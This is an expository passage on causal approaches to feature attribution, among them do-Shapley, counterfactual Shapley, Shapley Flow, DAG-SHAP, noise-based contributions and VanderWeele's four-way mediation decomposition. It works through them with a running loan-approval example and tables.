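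The middle position of causal Shapley values is less informative than it looks, because with two features and an additive model they are exactly the average of the marginal values and the values computed with causes first. With synergy, they can fall outside this range. The loan applicant's degree gets 7/16, more than either its marginal value of 5/16 or the 3/8 it gets when it comes first. The bike data include no independent measure of how much credit the season deserves, and Heskes and colleagues call for studies with users.

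### Explaining the outcome itself

A video-streaming company may want to know why its customers stay, which is a real outcome and not a model's output. In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) replace the model's output with the real outcome Y, so that v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]. They call the results do-Shapley values, which are the same as causal Shapley values when Y is a model's output.

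Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only attributions that meet four conditions. Three are causal versions of the efficiency, null-player and symmetry axioms, and causal symmetry implies the equal split. The fourth requires the contributions of any group of features to approximate, by weighted least squares, the effect of setting that group. This condition already specifies interventions, so we should expect the theorem to yield a value function based on them.

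Replacing f with Y matters most when the outcome causes the features. If a disease causes a fever, changing the patient's temperature doesn't change whether she has the disease, so the fever's do-Shapley value is zero. But a diagnostic model uses the temperature as an input, so the fever can have a nonzero causal Shapley value. *cc-Shapley* shows that this can mislead when the feature is a suppressor, which helps a model mainly by correcting for unwanted variation in another feature. Causal Shapley values gave a suppressor negative relevance, much as ordinary Shapley values did. That may describe the model accurately, but it isn't reliable evidence about the disease.

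Two customers with identical features can have different outcomes. The do-Shapley values add up to the expected outcome for customers with the same features, minus the overall average, so they don't fully explain why a particular customer left.

### When data can supply the answer

Most companies can't run an experiment for every set of features, so they have to calculate the effects of interventions from ordinary data and a causal graph. This isn't always possible. Suppose degrees lead to jobs, but family wealth, which the bank doesn't record, affects both. The bank then can't tell from its data how many of the applicants without degrees would get well-paid jobs if they had a degree. The worth of the degree alone could be anything from 3/8 to 7/8, its attribution anything from 1/4 to 1/2, and the pair's dividend anything from 0 to 1/2.

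An effect is identifiable if the graph and the data determine it. Jung and colleagues prove that all the effects needed for do-Shapley values are identifiable if no feature is connected to one of its direct effects by a chain of hidden common causes, and no hidden cause links a feature to the outcome. The example with family wealth fails this test. A computer can check the condition quickly, whereas checking every set of features separately takes time that doubles with each added feature. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) gives a faster check that takes time proportional to the number of features. A single set whose effect isn't identifiable invalidates the whole calculation, so it is worth running the check first.

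Jung and colleagues also developed three ways to estimate the values. The most robust combines a model of the outcome with a model of how the features arise, and it stays accurate if either model is correct. In simulations with three graphs, its feature rankings had correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true do-Shapley rankings, compared with −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for conditional Shapley values. Conditioning is therefore a poor substitute for intervention if the goal is to estimate do-Shapley values, but the simulations don't test whether that is the right goal.

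Each set of features can require its own formula and fitted models, which is impractical for large graphs. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) instead train one model of the entire data-generating process, based on the known causal graph. They simulate each intervention by setting the chosen features and letting the model generate the others. The model may differ internally from the real process, but it will still give the correct effect if it reproduces the distribution of the data and the effect is identifiable.

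They tested this on an artificial system for which they could compute the correct values, repeating the experiment 30 times. Models that fitted the data better gave more accurate attributions. To save time, they skip a feature X when the features already fixed block every path from X to the outcome, because fixing X then changes nothing. In large random graphs where each possible arrow had a 10% chance of appearing, this left about a tenth of the sets to evaluate. With 100 variables, training took 16 seconds, and explaining one case with 1,000 random orders took about 21 minutes, compared with 26 minutes without any shortcuts.

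The saving disappears when every feature affects the outcome directly, as both do in the bank's rule. Parafita and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to mistakes in the graph and lacks the protection against a badly fitted model that Jung and colleagues' most robust estimator provides.

### What would have happened to this person

Causal and do-Shapley values describe the average effects of interventions. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, argue that these averages can misdescribe an individual. In one example, a flu shot prevents flu in 90% of people and never causes it. Alice has the shot and catches flu anyway. The shot's interventional attribution is −0.81, because shots greatly reduce the average risk. But the shot made no difference to Alice, who would have caught flu without it too, since the shot never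 causes flu.

Lee and colleagues therefore start from what actually happened. They replace some of the person's features with those of a randomly chosen other person and ask how her outcome would have changed, keeping her unmeasured circumstances the same. The Shapley formula then divides the total change among the features. They prove that these counterfactual Shapley values have three properties, and report that no earlier method has all of them:

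- Admissibility: a feature gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with the observations.
- Explanatory power: a feature gets a nonzero value whenever any admissible method would give it one, apart from exact coincidences.
- Normality: a cause counts for more if it is unusual.

None of these properties specifies how to share a joint effect, so the split still comes from averaging over all orders. In a linear example, X1 affects the outcome directly with strength α. It also affects X2 with strength γ, and X2 affects the outcome with strength β. The counterfactual Shapley value of X1 is (α + βγ/2)x1, which includes the whole direct effect and half of the indirect one, just as causal Shapley values do. If α equals −βγ/2, X1 gets zero even though it affects the outcome both directly and through X2. Lee and colleagues suggest also reporting the variance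 of the contributions, which would reveal the cancellation.

For the loan applicant, the arrow between degree and job no longer matters. The bank would refuse her without her degree, whatever happened to her job, and it would also refuse her without her job. Half of other applicants lack a degree, half lack a well-paid job, and 5/8 lack at least one. Replacing either feature therefore lowers her chance of approval by 1/2 on average, and replacing both lowers it by 5/8. Each feature gets 5/16. The dividend is now −3/8, because failing either requirement is enough for the bank to refuse her.

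The arrow matters again if the bank looks only at the job and degrees lead to jobs. We then need to know whether this applicant would have had a well-paid job without her degree. Even with no hidden common causes, the data are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1/3 that she would have, so the degree's attribution could be from 1/6 to 1/4. Assigning degrees at random wouldn't narrow this range, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without a degree. Lee and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no variables, observational data with no causal assumptions give no information about counterfactual Shapley values.

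A further assumption can get around this. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides credit among a program's actions in reinforcement learning, where the program learns from rewards. It assumes that a variable keeps its observed value if its causes stay the same, and takes a new value drawn at random if they change. Under the same assumption, the applicant would have a 1/4 chance of a well-paid job without a degree, and the degree's attribution would be 3/16.

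Lee and colleagues also tested their method on classifiers of coloured handwritten digits, one of which received only greyscale images. Conditional Shapley values for colour were the same for both classifiers. Interventional values correctly gave colour no credit for the greyscale classifier, but they gave colour credit for the other classifier even on white zeros, where changing the hue has no effect. The counterfactual method produced a range that included zero in those cases. This supports the method's treatment of irrelevant features, but the experiment doesn't test how it divides synergy.

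### Does an effect get credit for what it inherits?

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that intervening on an effect credits it with influence that it inherited from its cause. In their example, X1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus independent noise with the same distribution, and the output is the larger of the two. When X1 is 1 and X2 is 2, they calculate causal Shapley values of 3/4 for X1 and 5/4 for X2. They call this misleading because X1 helped make X2 large.

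Their calculation uses 0 as the starting output but averages over the features everywhere else. Starting from the average output, which is 1, gives 1/4 to X1 and 3/4 to X2. X2 still gets more, so the objection doesn't depend on this mistake.

Parafita and colleagues explain that intervening on a variable cuts the influence of its parents. Taken literally, the objection doesn't account for this. If someone sets X2 to 2, the output is 2 whatever X1 is, so none of X2's effect is inherited from X1.

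But if the attribution is supposed to trace the output to its sources, X1 and the noise in X2 should get 1/2 each, because X2 is 1 above its average and half of that excess came from X1. The corrected causal Shapley values give X1 only 1/4, because the Shapley formula splits the overlap, which has a dividend of −1/2, equally between the two features. Simulating the interventions correctly doesn't prevent this. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) instead separates what each variable adds from what it gets from its ancestors.

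In this example X2 is never smaller than X1, so the output always equals X2 and there is only overlap to divide. Sun and colleagues give an example with synergy instead, in which a model predicts heart attack risk. Judging by average causal effects, a higher body-mass index adds 5 percentage points and shorter sleep adds 4, but the prediction rises by 11. They suggest attributing, for instance, 6.5 points to body-mass index and 4.5 to sleep, which gives body-mass index three quarters of the extra 2 points. Splitting the extra points equally would give 6 and 5, and the causal effects they report provide no reason to prefer either division.

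## Can credit go to causal links or noise instead of features?

A feature's value combines what the feature inherits from its causes with what it adds. Sun and colleagues objected that causal Shapley values credit a feature with both. One way to separate them is to credit the arrows of the causal graph, so that the degree's effect through the job gets its own number. Another is to credit each variable's noise term, the part of the variable that its parents in the graph don't determine. Both approaches change the players in Shapley's game, but the new players can still interact, so the formula still has to divide what they contribute only in combination.

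### Arrows as players

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) adapts an example from Pearl in which a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both affect whether the pavement is wet. The model receives all four features but uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Marginal Shapley values give the season no credit, although changing the season would change the prediction. If the season determines everything else, adding causes before their effects gives the season all the credit, although switching on the sprinkler would also change the prediction. Causal Shapley values divide the credit between the season and the features it affects, so a feature can lose credit just because the graph also includes a feature it affects.

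Shapley Flow gives the credit to arrows instead. It compares the case with a background case, such as a typical patient. At the start, every arrow carries its parent's background value. Adding an arrow passes the parent's current value to the child and updates the child's value. The method uses a depth-first search, following each new value along one path to the output before returning to the last fork to try another. When the new value reaches the output, every arrow on that path gets credit for the resulting change. The method then averages each arrow's credit over all possible orders of the search.

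Suppose all graduates have well-paid jobs and no one else does, and we compare an applicant who has both a degree and a well-paid job with one who has neither. The degree affects the bank's decision along two paths, one direct and one through the job. Updating the first path changes nothing, because the bank requires both a degree and a well-paid job, and updating the second secures the loan. Each path therefore gets 1/2, as does each arrow on it.

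If we add up each feature's outgoing arrows, the degree gets 1 and the job gets 1/2. This exceeds the total of 1 because the same half passes through two arrows in a row and is counted twice. The credit flowing into each intermediate feature equals the credit flowing out, so Shapley Flow doesn't have to decide whether the inherited half belongs to the degree or the job. It still has to divide the joint effect between the two paths, and it splits it equally.

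### Where the model begins

Wang and colleagues use the same idea to reinterpret the dispute over whether an attribution should be true to the model or to the data. They draw a boundary across the graph that separates the variables without parents from the output, and treat everything on the output's side as the model. For any such boundary, the credit on the arrows that cross it adds up to the full difference in output.

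If the boundary is just before the program, the model is the program alone, and the result is the marginal attribution. If the boundary is just after the season, the model also includes the rain, the sprinkler and the pavement, and the season gets all the credit because it is the only input. So an attribution that puts causes first is also true to a model, but a larger one.

This helps specify what an explanation covers, but an auditor still has to choose the boundary. Conditioning without a graph is also still not a good guide to causes. Wang and colleagues trained a survival model on 18 measurements from 9,932 people and compared a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old. In these data, older people tend to die sooner, and the attribution for age was 0.1 with the marginal method and 0.16 with causes first. The conditional method gave −0.26, as if the extra years were protective. The 40-year-old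 had a serum magnesium level typical of older people. When the method added magnesium before age, the expected age rose above 40, so adding the person's actual age lowered the predicted risk.

Shapley Flow also requires boundary consistency: an arrow crossed by two boundaries must get the same credit under both. Without this condition, adding detail to one part of the graph could change the credit elsewhere. Averaging over every possible order can violate it, so the method uses only depth-first orders. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies boundary consistency and versions of the efficiency, linearity and null-player axioms for arrows.

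The restriction on orders affects how synergy is divided among three or more features. Suppose a model multiplies three features, each of which changes from 0 to 1. If the features have separate sources, each gets 1/3 of the credit. If the first two instead have a common parent that determines both, a depth-first search follows both of the parent's paths either before or after the third feature, never one on each side of it. The third feature therefore comes last in half of the orders and gets 1/2, while the other two get 1/4 each. Wang and colleagues added such parents to their survival graph, including a "blood pressure" node above the systolic and diastolic readings. Adding a parent to tidy up a graph may also change how an interaction is divided.

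In tests with linear models, Shapley Flow recovered direct and indirect effects without error. The marginal method made errors only on indirect effects, and the other two methods made errors on both. This is good evidence that Shapley Flow can separate the two kinds of effect. But linear models have no synergy, so the tests can't show whether equal division between paths is right. Wang and colleagues also describe their survival graph as an oversimplification based on a limited understanding of the causes.

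### Path coefficients and products

Crediting paths is much older than SHAP. In 1918 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced path coefficients, which measure an effect along a path by multiplying the strengths of its arrows. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) gives an example with X2 = 2X1, X3 = 3X1 and Y = 5X1 + X2 + X3. When X1 rises from 0 to 1, Y rises by 10. Of this, 5 comes directly from X1, 2 through X2 and 3 through X3.

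This method fails when features are multiplied together. If X2 = X1 and Y = X1 × X2, raising X1 from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1. But if only one path carries the change, the other factor stays at 0, and so does Y. The natural direct and indirect effects used in mediation analysis are therefore both 0, although the total effect is 1.

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) first proposed the recursive Shapley value, which handles this case by starting at the sources and working downstream. It first divides the total change among the sources. Then, at each node, it treats the outgoing arrows as players. A group of arrows is worth the credit the node would have received if only those arrows had carried the node's new value. The Shapley formula divides the node's credit among the arrows, and the calculation repeats at the next node.

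Singal and Michailidis prove that this is the only rule that conserves credit at each node, gives the same credit to arrows that make the same difference, gives none to arrows that make no difference, and is linear. For linear models, it reproduces Wright's path coefficients. For the product, it gives each path 1/2, because the two arrows leaving X1 are interchangeable and the symmetry axiom, here applied to arrows, requires them to get equal credit.

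In the original loan example, where 3/4 of graduates and 1/4 of other applicants have well-paid jobs, giving a degree to someone without one raises the expected output from 0 to 3/4. If only the direct path carried the change, the expected output would be 1/4, the chance that she would have a well-paid job without the degree. If only the path through the job carried it, the output would stay at 0. The interaction between the paths is therefore 3/4 − 1/4 − 0 = 1/2. Splitting it equally gives the direct path a total of 1/2 and the path through the job 1/4.

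Half of all applicants already have degrees, so averaging over the population halves these amounts to 1/4 and 1/8. They add up to the 3/8 that the degree gets when causes come first. The recursive method therefore breaks down the cause's credit, while ordering the features gives only the total. The other 1/4 of the applicant's 5/8 comes from her having a well-paid job, which not every graduate has. Singal and Michailidis explain the average effect of changing the sources, so their calculation leaves out this 1/4 unless the analyst makes the job's noise a source.

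### Three arrows, three orders

Sun and colleagues want feature credits that add up to the total, so a flow that counts the same credit at several features isn't enough for them. They also set two requirements for handling causes. The first, externality, is that a cause must be able to receive credit for its interactions with its effects, which it can't if causes are always added before their effects. The second, exogeneity, is that a feature should get credit only for influence it didn't inherit. They say that Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value fail this second requirement because only sources can generate credit. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because an analyst can add a noise term for each variable as another source, as Wang and colleagues did in their survival graph.

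Sun and colleagues' method, DAG-SHAP, also uses arrows as players. Adding an arrow makes it carry its parent's value from the case being explained, without changing the parent's other arrows. Arrows into a feature must be added before arrows out of it. The method averages over all orders that follow this rule and gives each feature the total credit of its outgoing arrows.

The loan graph has three arrows: from degree to job, from degree to decision, and from job to decision. The arrow from degree to job must come before the arrow from job to decision, so three of the six possible orders remain.

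| Order | Degree → job | Degree → decision | Job → decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree → job, degree → decision, job → decision | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Degree → job, job → decision, degree → decision | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Degree → decision, degree → job, job → decision | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Average | 1/12 | 1/3 | 5/24 |

The first arrow adds nothing in the top two rows. Fixing the degree that influences the job raises the chance of a well-paid job to 3/4, but the program still reads a random applicant's degree. The expected output is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, the same as the average. In the middle row, the degree reaches the decision after the job, so it can be credited with the synergy between them. This order gives the degree the externality that Sun and colleagues want.

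The degree gets 1/12 + 1/3 = 5/12, and the job gets 5/24. The degree's share is between the 3/8 it gets with causes first and the 7/16 it gets from causal Shapley values. If the degree fully determines the job, the job gets no credit, because fixing the arrow from degree to job already gives the job its actual value. This holds even if the bank reads only the job, so a copied video would also get no credit.

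An arrow of zero strength can still shift credit. Suppose again that a degree makes no difference to anyone's job, so that without an arrow between them the degree and the job get 3/8 each. If the analyst draws a zero-strength arrow from degree to job, DAG-SHAP gives 1/3 to the degree and 5/12 to the job. The zero-strength arrow must come before the job's arrow, so the job's arrow comes after the degree's direct arrow in two of the three possible orders, and the job gets two thirds of the synergy. This shift is a third as large as the one from putting causes first, but is no better justified.

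Sun and colleagues also apply their method to their earlier example, in which X2 is X1 plus noise and the output is the larger of the two. For X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, they report 3/2 for X1 and 1/2 for X2, and argue that X1 deserves more because it also affects the output through X2. But they again use 0 as the starting output. If we start from the average output of 1 instead, the arrow from X1 to X2 gets 4/9, the direct arrow from X1 to the output gets 1/18 and the arrow from X2 to the output gets 1/2, so each feature gets 1/2 in total.

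This corrected answer still counts in the method's favour because it matches the equal shares from tracing the output to its sources, whereas causal Shapley values gave X1 only 1/4. But the example doesn't show that the cause deserves more than the effect. Sun and colleagues also report that DAG-SHAP performed better than existing methods on real and synthetic data. As with the earlier experiments on marginal and conditional values, this comparison depends on what counts as a correct attribution.

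### What each variable adds

Janzing and colleagues use late trains as an example in their 2020 work on intrinsic contributions. Train A delays train B, which delays train C, and the railway may want to know how much delay B added. They compare the actual delay with what would happen if B added nothing to the delay it inherited from A. If they instead assumed that B arrived on time, they would also credit B with removing A's delay.

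Their method needs a structural equation for each variable, which calculates its value from its parents and a noise term. The noise terms must be independent of one another. Substituting the equations into each other gives the outcome as a function of the noise terms alone, Y = F(N1, …, Nn). The noise terms are the players, and the value of a set of them is how much knowing them reduces uncertainty about Y. The analyst can measure uncertainty by variance or entropy. The Shapley formula then gives each variable the credit for its own noise.

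When the players are independent, they aren't redundant with each other. If the measure is variance, their dividends are the variance components described earlier, which can't be negative, so any remaining interaction must be synergy.

In the loan example, the degree has no parents, so it is its own noise term. The job's noise determines whether an applicant would have a well-paid job if she had a degree, which is true for 3/4 of applicants. Whether she would have one without a degree doesn't matter, because the bank would refuse her anyway. As before, the degree alone explains 9/64 of the output's variance of 15/64, or 60%. The job's noise alone explains 3/64, or 20%, and the remaining 20% is their interaction. Dividing the interaction equally gives the degree 70% and the job 30%.

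| Method | Degree's share of variance | Job's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Features as players, equal division | 50% | 50% |
| Features as players, degree first | 60% | 40% |
| Noise terms as players, equal division | 70% | 30% |

The pair's dividend was −3/64 with features as players, but it is +3/64 with noise terms, because the job no longer gets credit for being evidence of a degree. Putting the degree first also removes that credit, but gives the job all the remaining synergy. In this example, using noise terms also avoids the jump for arrows of zero strength. If degrees don't affect jobs, the degree, the job's noise and their interaction each explain a third of the variance, and dividing the interaction equally gives each feature 50%.

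The two noise terms can also be the players when we explain the applicant's single prediction. They get 7/16 and 3/16, the same as the causal Shapley values. This agreement is specific to the bank's rule. If the bank looked only at the job, and every graduate and no one else had a well-paid job, the job would have no noise and would get no credit, whereas causal Shapley values would give it half.

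Janzing and colleagues argue that we can intervene on noise by intervening on the variable itself, although nobody can observe the noise directly or set it. In the loan example, we would leave each applicant's degree alone and redraw her job, with the usual chance of a well-paid one given whether she has a degree. Unlike an ordinary intervention, this preserves the joint distribution of degrees and jobs.

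The right kind of intervention depends on what the analyst wants to know. In another example from the same paper, three authors take turns adding one section to a document. Each author's intrinsic contribution is the section they wrote. But the last author could have corrected the earlier sections, so they had more influence over the final text than the first. A manager who wants to know who could have prevented an error needs an ordinary intervention, which includes that influence.

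The credit also depends on which variables are in the graph. If we insert an exact copy of a variable between it and its effect, the copy gets no credit and the other variables' credit stays the same. If we leave out a variable's ancestors, the variable gets credit for everything they contributed. Leaving out an intermediate variable can also change the shares, because its noise merges with the downstream variable's noise. An interaction among three noise terms then becomes an interaction between two, so the remaining cause gets half of it instead of a third.

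Do-Shapley values explain only the expected outcome for people with the same features. To explain a person's actual outcome, Parafita and colleagues add the outcome's own noise as another player. If this noise is added to the rest of the outcome's equation, and no hidden cause affects the outcome, the features keep their attributions and the noise gets the difference between the actual and expected outcomes. But a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, generally can't have additive noise that is independent of the features. The noise may then interact with the features, and its share would depend on how one divides that interaction.

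### When the mechanism creates the interaction

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, also base their measure on noise, but they don't divide interactions. They start from studies of twins. To measure how much genes explain a trait, we can imagine a twin who has the same environment but a fresh draw of genes, and ask how much the two would differ. For a set of variables S, with N as all the noise terms and N′ as a fresh draw for the terms in S only, the measure is

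ξ(S) = Var( Y(N) − Y(N′) ) / ( 2 Var(Y) ).

The result is between 0 and 1. It includes every interaction that involves S, so the numbers for two variables can add up to more than the number for both together. The excess is the explainability of their interaction:

ξ(1 and 2) = ξ(1) + ξ(2) − ξ(1 or 2).

Gao and Zhao extend this to any combination of "and", "or" and "not", a system they call the explanation algebra. They prove that explainability behaves like a probability on this algebra, so a Venn diagram can display the results. In the loan example, the degree has an explainability of 80% and the job 40%. The two overlap by 20%, which leaves 60% for the degree without the job and 20% for the job without the degree.

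They applied the measure to the incomes of 36,566 American adults in 1994, and to a sample from 2018. In their graph, sex and race affect education, and all three affect income. Depending on the age group and year, education explained 5.4% to 15.7% of the variance in log income and sex explained 1.3% to 9.3%. The interaction between sex and education made up about a third to a half of the total for sex, which suggests that education affects income differently for men and women. A rule that gave this interaction entirely to education would therefore reduce the total for sex by up to about half. Two other ways of modelling the noise gave considerably different estimates.

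Gao and Zhao also show that the same data and model can have an interaction under one causal mechanism and none under another. Suppose two variables, W1 and W2, are independent in the data, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's output is W2. If W2 was generated without W1, there is no interaction and W1 gets no credit. But W2 could instead have been generated by multiplying W1 by an independent noise term that is also −1 or 1. In that case, neither W1 nor the noise explains any of the variance alone, so all of it comes from their interaction. Dividing the interaction equally gives W1 half the credit for an output that doesn't appear to involve it.

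The same mechanism has the opposite effect when the model multiplies its inputs. The output is then W1 × W1 × noise, which equals the noise.

| Model's output | How W2 arises | W1 alone explains | W2's noise alone explains | Their interaction explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | Independently of W1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| W2 | W1 × noise | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| W1 × W2 | Independently of W1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
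| W1 × W2 | W1 × noise | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The bottom two rows are surprising because a product of two independent features is the textbook example of synergy. The program multiplies its inputs in both rows, so an explanation of the program would show synergy in both. But an explanation in terms of noise shows an interaction only when W2 arises independently.

Knowing that there is an arrow from W1 to W2 isn't enough, because if the arrow had zero strength, the rows where W2 arises independently would still apply. We also need to know the structural equation. We can't learn it from data on W1 and W2, or from an experiment that sets W1, because W2 is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever value W1 has.

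Janzing and colleagues defend the dependence on the equation with a practical example of the same pattern. A message encrypted with a random key looks unrelated to the original text, but the text clearly contributed to it, because anyone with the key can recover the text. Their argument is convincing when the mechanism is known, as it is for encryption, but it helps less with degrees and jobs, where nobody knows the equation.

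When the equations are missing, explainability is generally only partly determined. Gao and Zhao get around this by assuming that people keep the same rank whatever their causes are. Someone who would earn more than another person if each had a degree would never earn less if neither had one. In the example, this assumption implies that W1 has no effect on W2, because W2 has the same distribution for both values of W1. Their estimates would therefore always match the rows in which W2 arises independently, even if W2 was actually the hidden product.

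## Does a causal graph name an owner for the interaction?

Three methods used the same graph, with an arrow from degree to job, but divided the 5/8 that needs explaining differently. Putting causes first gave the applicant's degree 3/8, DAG-SHAP gave it 5/12, and causal Shapley values gave it 7/16. One of these methods could still be right, and the interaction could still belong to one of the two features once we know which causes the other. Epidemiologists have faced a version of this question since 1992, when James Robins and Sander Greenland showed that a treatment's effect can be split into a direct and an indirect part in two ways. Mediation analysis, the field that studies this split, measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator.

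### Two ways to split one effect

Suppose degrees lead to jobs, and we change an applicant's degree from 0 to 1. As before, her chance of approval rises from 0 to 3/4, which is the total effect of the degree.

To split it, we have to imagine mixed cases, such as an applicant who has a degree but also has the job she would have had without one. Write M(a) for her job if her degree is a, and Y(a, m) for the bank's decision if her degree is a and her job is m. There are then two direct effects and two indirect ones:

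| Effect | Definition | Average in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1/4 |
| Total direct | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 3/4 |
| Pure indirect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
| Total indirect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 1/2 |

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the degree changes but the job stays the same. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the degree stays the same but the job becomes what it would have been if the degree had changed. Judea Pearl called these natural effects in 2001 because the mediator, here the job, takes the value it would naturally have had, which can differ from person to person.

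The total effect is 3/4, which is the sum of the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect (1/4 + 1/2), and also of the total direct effect and the pure indirect effect (3/4 + 0). The path through the job accounts for two thirds of the degree's effect in the first split and none of it in the second, although both splits use the same arrows, data and rule for approving loans. Heskes and colleagues' split into direct and indirect effects also depends on which change comes first.

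*The Book of Why*, by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, has a starker example, which *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells. A drug activates proteins, and the drug and proteins then attack a disease together. The drug does nothing without the activated proteins, so its direct effect is zero, and the proteins do nothing without the drug, so the drug's indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug works. A graph of this process has arrows from the drug to the proteins and from each to the disease, but the arrows don't show whether to credit the cure to the drug or the proteins.

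### Four parts instead of two

In 2014 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed splitting the total effect into four parts. For a mediator that is either 0 or 1, let I = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0). This has the same form as a pair's dividend, and for the bank's rule it is always 1.

| Part | Definition | Requires | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | Neither mediation nor interaction | 0 |
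| Reference interaction | I × M(0) | Interaction only | 1/4 |
| Mediated interaction | I × [M(1) − M(0)] | Both | 1/2 |
| Pure indirect effect | [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] × [M(1) − M(0)] | Mediation only | 0 |

A quarter of applicants would have a well-paid job even without a degree. They lack only the degree for approval, and the effect of giving them one is the reference interaction. A degree also raises the share of applicants with well-paid jobs by 1/2. That increase leads to approvals only because the same people now have degrees, so its effect is the mediated interaction. The first and last parts are zero because neither a degree nor a job leads to approval on its own.

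The two earlier splits differ only in whether they add the mediated interaction to the indirect effect or the direct effect. The recursive Shapley value divides it equally between the two effects, so its attributions of 1/2 to the direct path and 1/4 to the path through the job are halfway between those of the two splits.

*Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) describes a "pure" effect as one that includes no interaction. This is true of the pure indirect effect but not of the pure direct effect, which contains the reference interaction. In the loan example, the pure direct effect is 1/4 and consists entirely of interaction.

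Researchers usually count the mediated interaction as indirect. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) does so in its main analysis and gives the four parts only as an alternative. VanderWeele also leans toward calling it indirect when the question is how much of an effect is mediated, because it arises only if the treatment changes the mediator. The case for calling it direct is that it also requires the interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, write that analysts often treat the mediated interaction as a nuisance, and argue that it can have a clinical meaning of its own.

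VanderWeele applied the four-way split to a genetic variant that raises the risk of lung cancer and also affects how much people smoke. The data covered 1,836 people with lung cancer and 1,452 without. People with two copies of the variant had 1.77 times the risk of people with none, an excess of 0.77.

| Part | Excess risk | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect (no smoking) | 0.30 | 39% |
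| Reference interaction | 0.42 | 55% |
| Mediated interaction | 0.034 | 4% |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.014 | 2% |

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the reference interaction runs from 0.11 to 0.73, and the one for the controlled direct effect includes zero. If the point estimates are right, the choice between the two splits matters very little here, since it moves only 4% of the effect. The reference interaction is more ambiguous. Mediation analysis counts it as a direct effect of the gene because the gene didn't cause the smoking involved, but it would disappear without smoking. Calling it "direct" describes its path through the graph and doesn't show that the gene, rather than smoking, deserves the credit.

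### Giving a degree and taking one away

The parts also depend on the starting point. Suppose we take a degree away from a graduate instead of giving one to a non-graduate. The total effect is now −3/4. If she loses the degree but keeps the job she had with it, her chance of approval falls from 3/4 to 0. If she keeps the degree but has the job she would have had without it, her chance falls to 1/4, a drop of 1/2. These losses add up to 5/4, which is 1/2 more than the total loss, so the mediated interaction is +1/2.

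When we gave the degree, the pure indirect effect was zero. Now it is two thirds the size of the total effect, although the graph and the bank's rule haven't changed. An applicant who meets neither requirement gains nothing by meeting just one, but an applicant who meets both needs to keep both.

The analyst must also choose a level of the mediator for the controlled direct effect. The table for the loan example used 0 (no well-paid job). If we fix the job at 1 instead, the controlled direct effect is 1, because a degree then guarantees approval, and the reference interaction becomes −3/4. The other two parts stay the same. So even the amount labelled "interaction" depends on a choice that the causal graph doesn't determine.

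### Time, action and conditions

People who want to name an owner can appeal to time as well as to the arrows, but time can support either feature. The degree came first and helped to bring about the job, so it seems natural to trace the approval back to the degree. However, the degree alone did not secure the loan, and the job completed what the bank required. An analyst who puts causes first gives the interaction to the job for this reason, under the rule that the last member of a set to arrive receives its dividend. Naming an owner from the order of events therefore requires a further premise about whether starting a process or completing it earns the credit. Completing it does not obviously earn more, since few people would say that the second key turned in a safe with two locks did more than the first to open it.

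Another reason is that someone can act on one of the variables. A college can offer degrees, so it may want to count everything that a degree would change. Changing everyone's degree from 0 to 1 raises the approval rate by 3/4. An employment agency can make the same argument about jobs. Changing everyone's job from 0 to 1 raises the approval rate by 1/2, because half of all applicants have degrees. Both effects consist entirely of interaction, and they add up to 5/4, although the approval rate can't rise by more than 1. The college and the agency can each use its own number to plan, but we can't credit the whole interaction to both variables.

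Policy analysts sometimes ask how much of a treatment's effect would disappear if they fixed the mediator's value. If nobody could have a well-paid job, the degree's whole effect would disappear, including the 1/4 that did not pass through the job. If everyone had one, the degree's effect would rise from 3/4 to 1. Using actions to assign the interaction to a feature therefore requires deciding who acts and what they would do, and the graph specifies neither.

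The last reason treats one variable as a cause and the other as a condition that modifies its effect. An engineer might say that a spark caused a fire and that oxygen was merely present. Effect modification is different from interaction. Two variables interact when the effect of setting both differs from the sum of the effects of setting each alone. A variable modifies an effect when the effect differs between groups with different values of that variable, even if setting the variable would change nothing. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains that the four-way split doesn't measure effect modification, because a modifier need not have any causal effect on the outcome.

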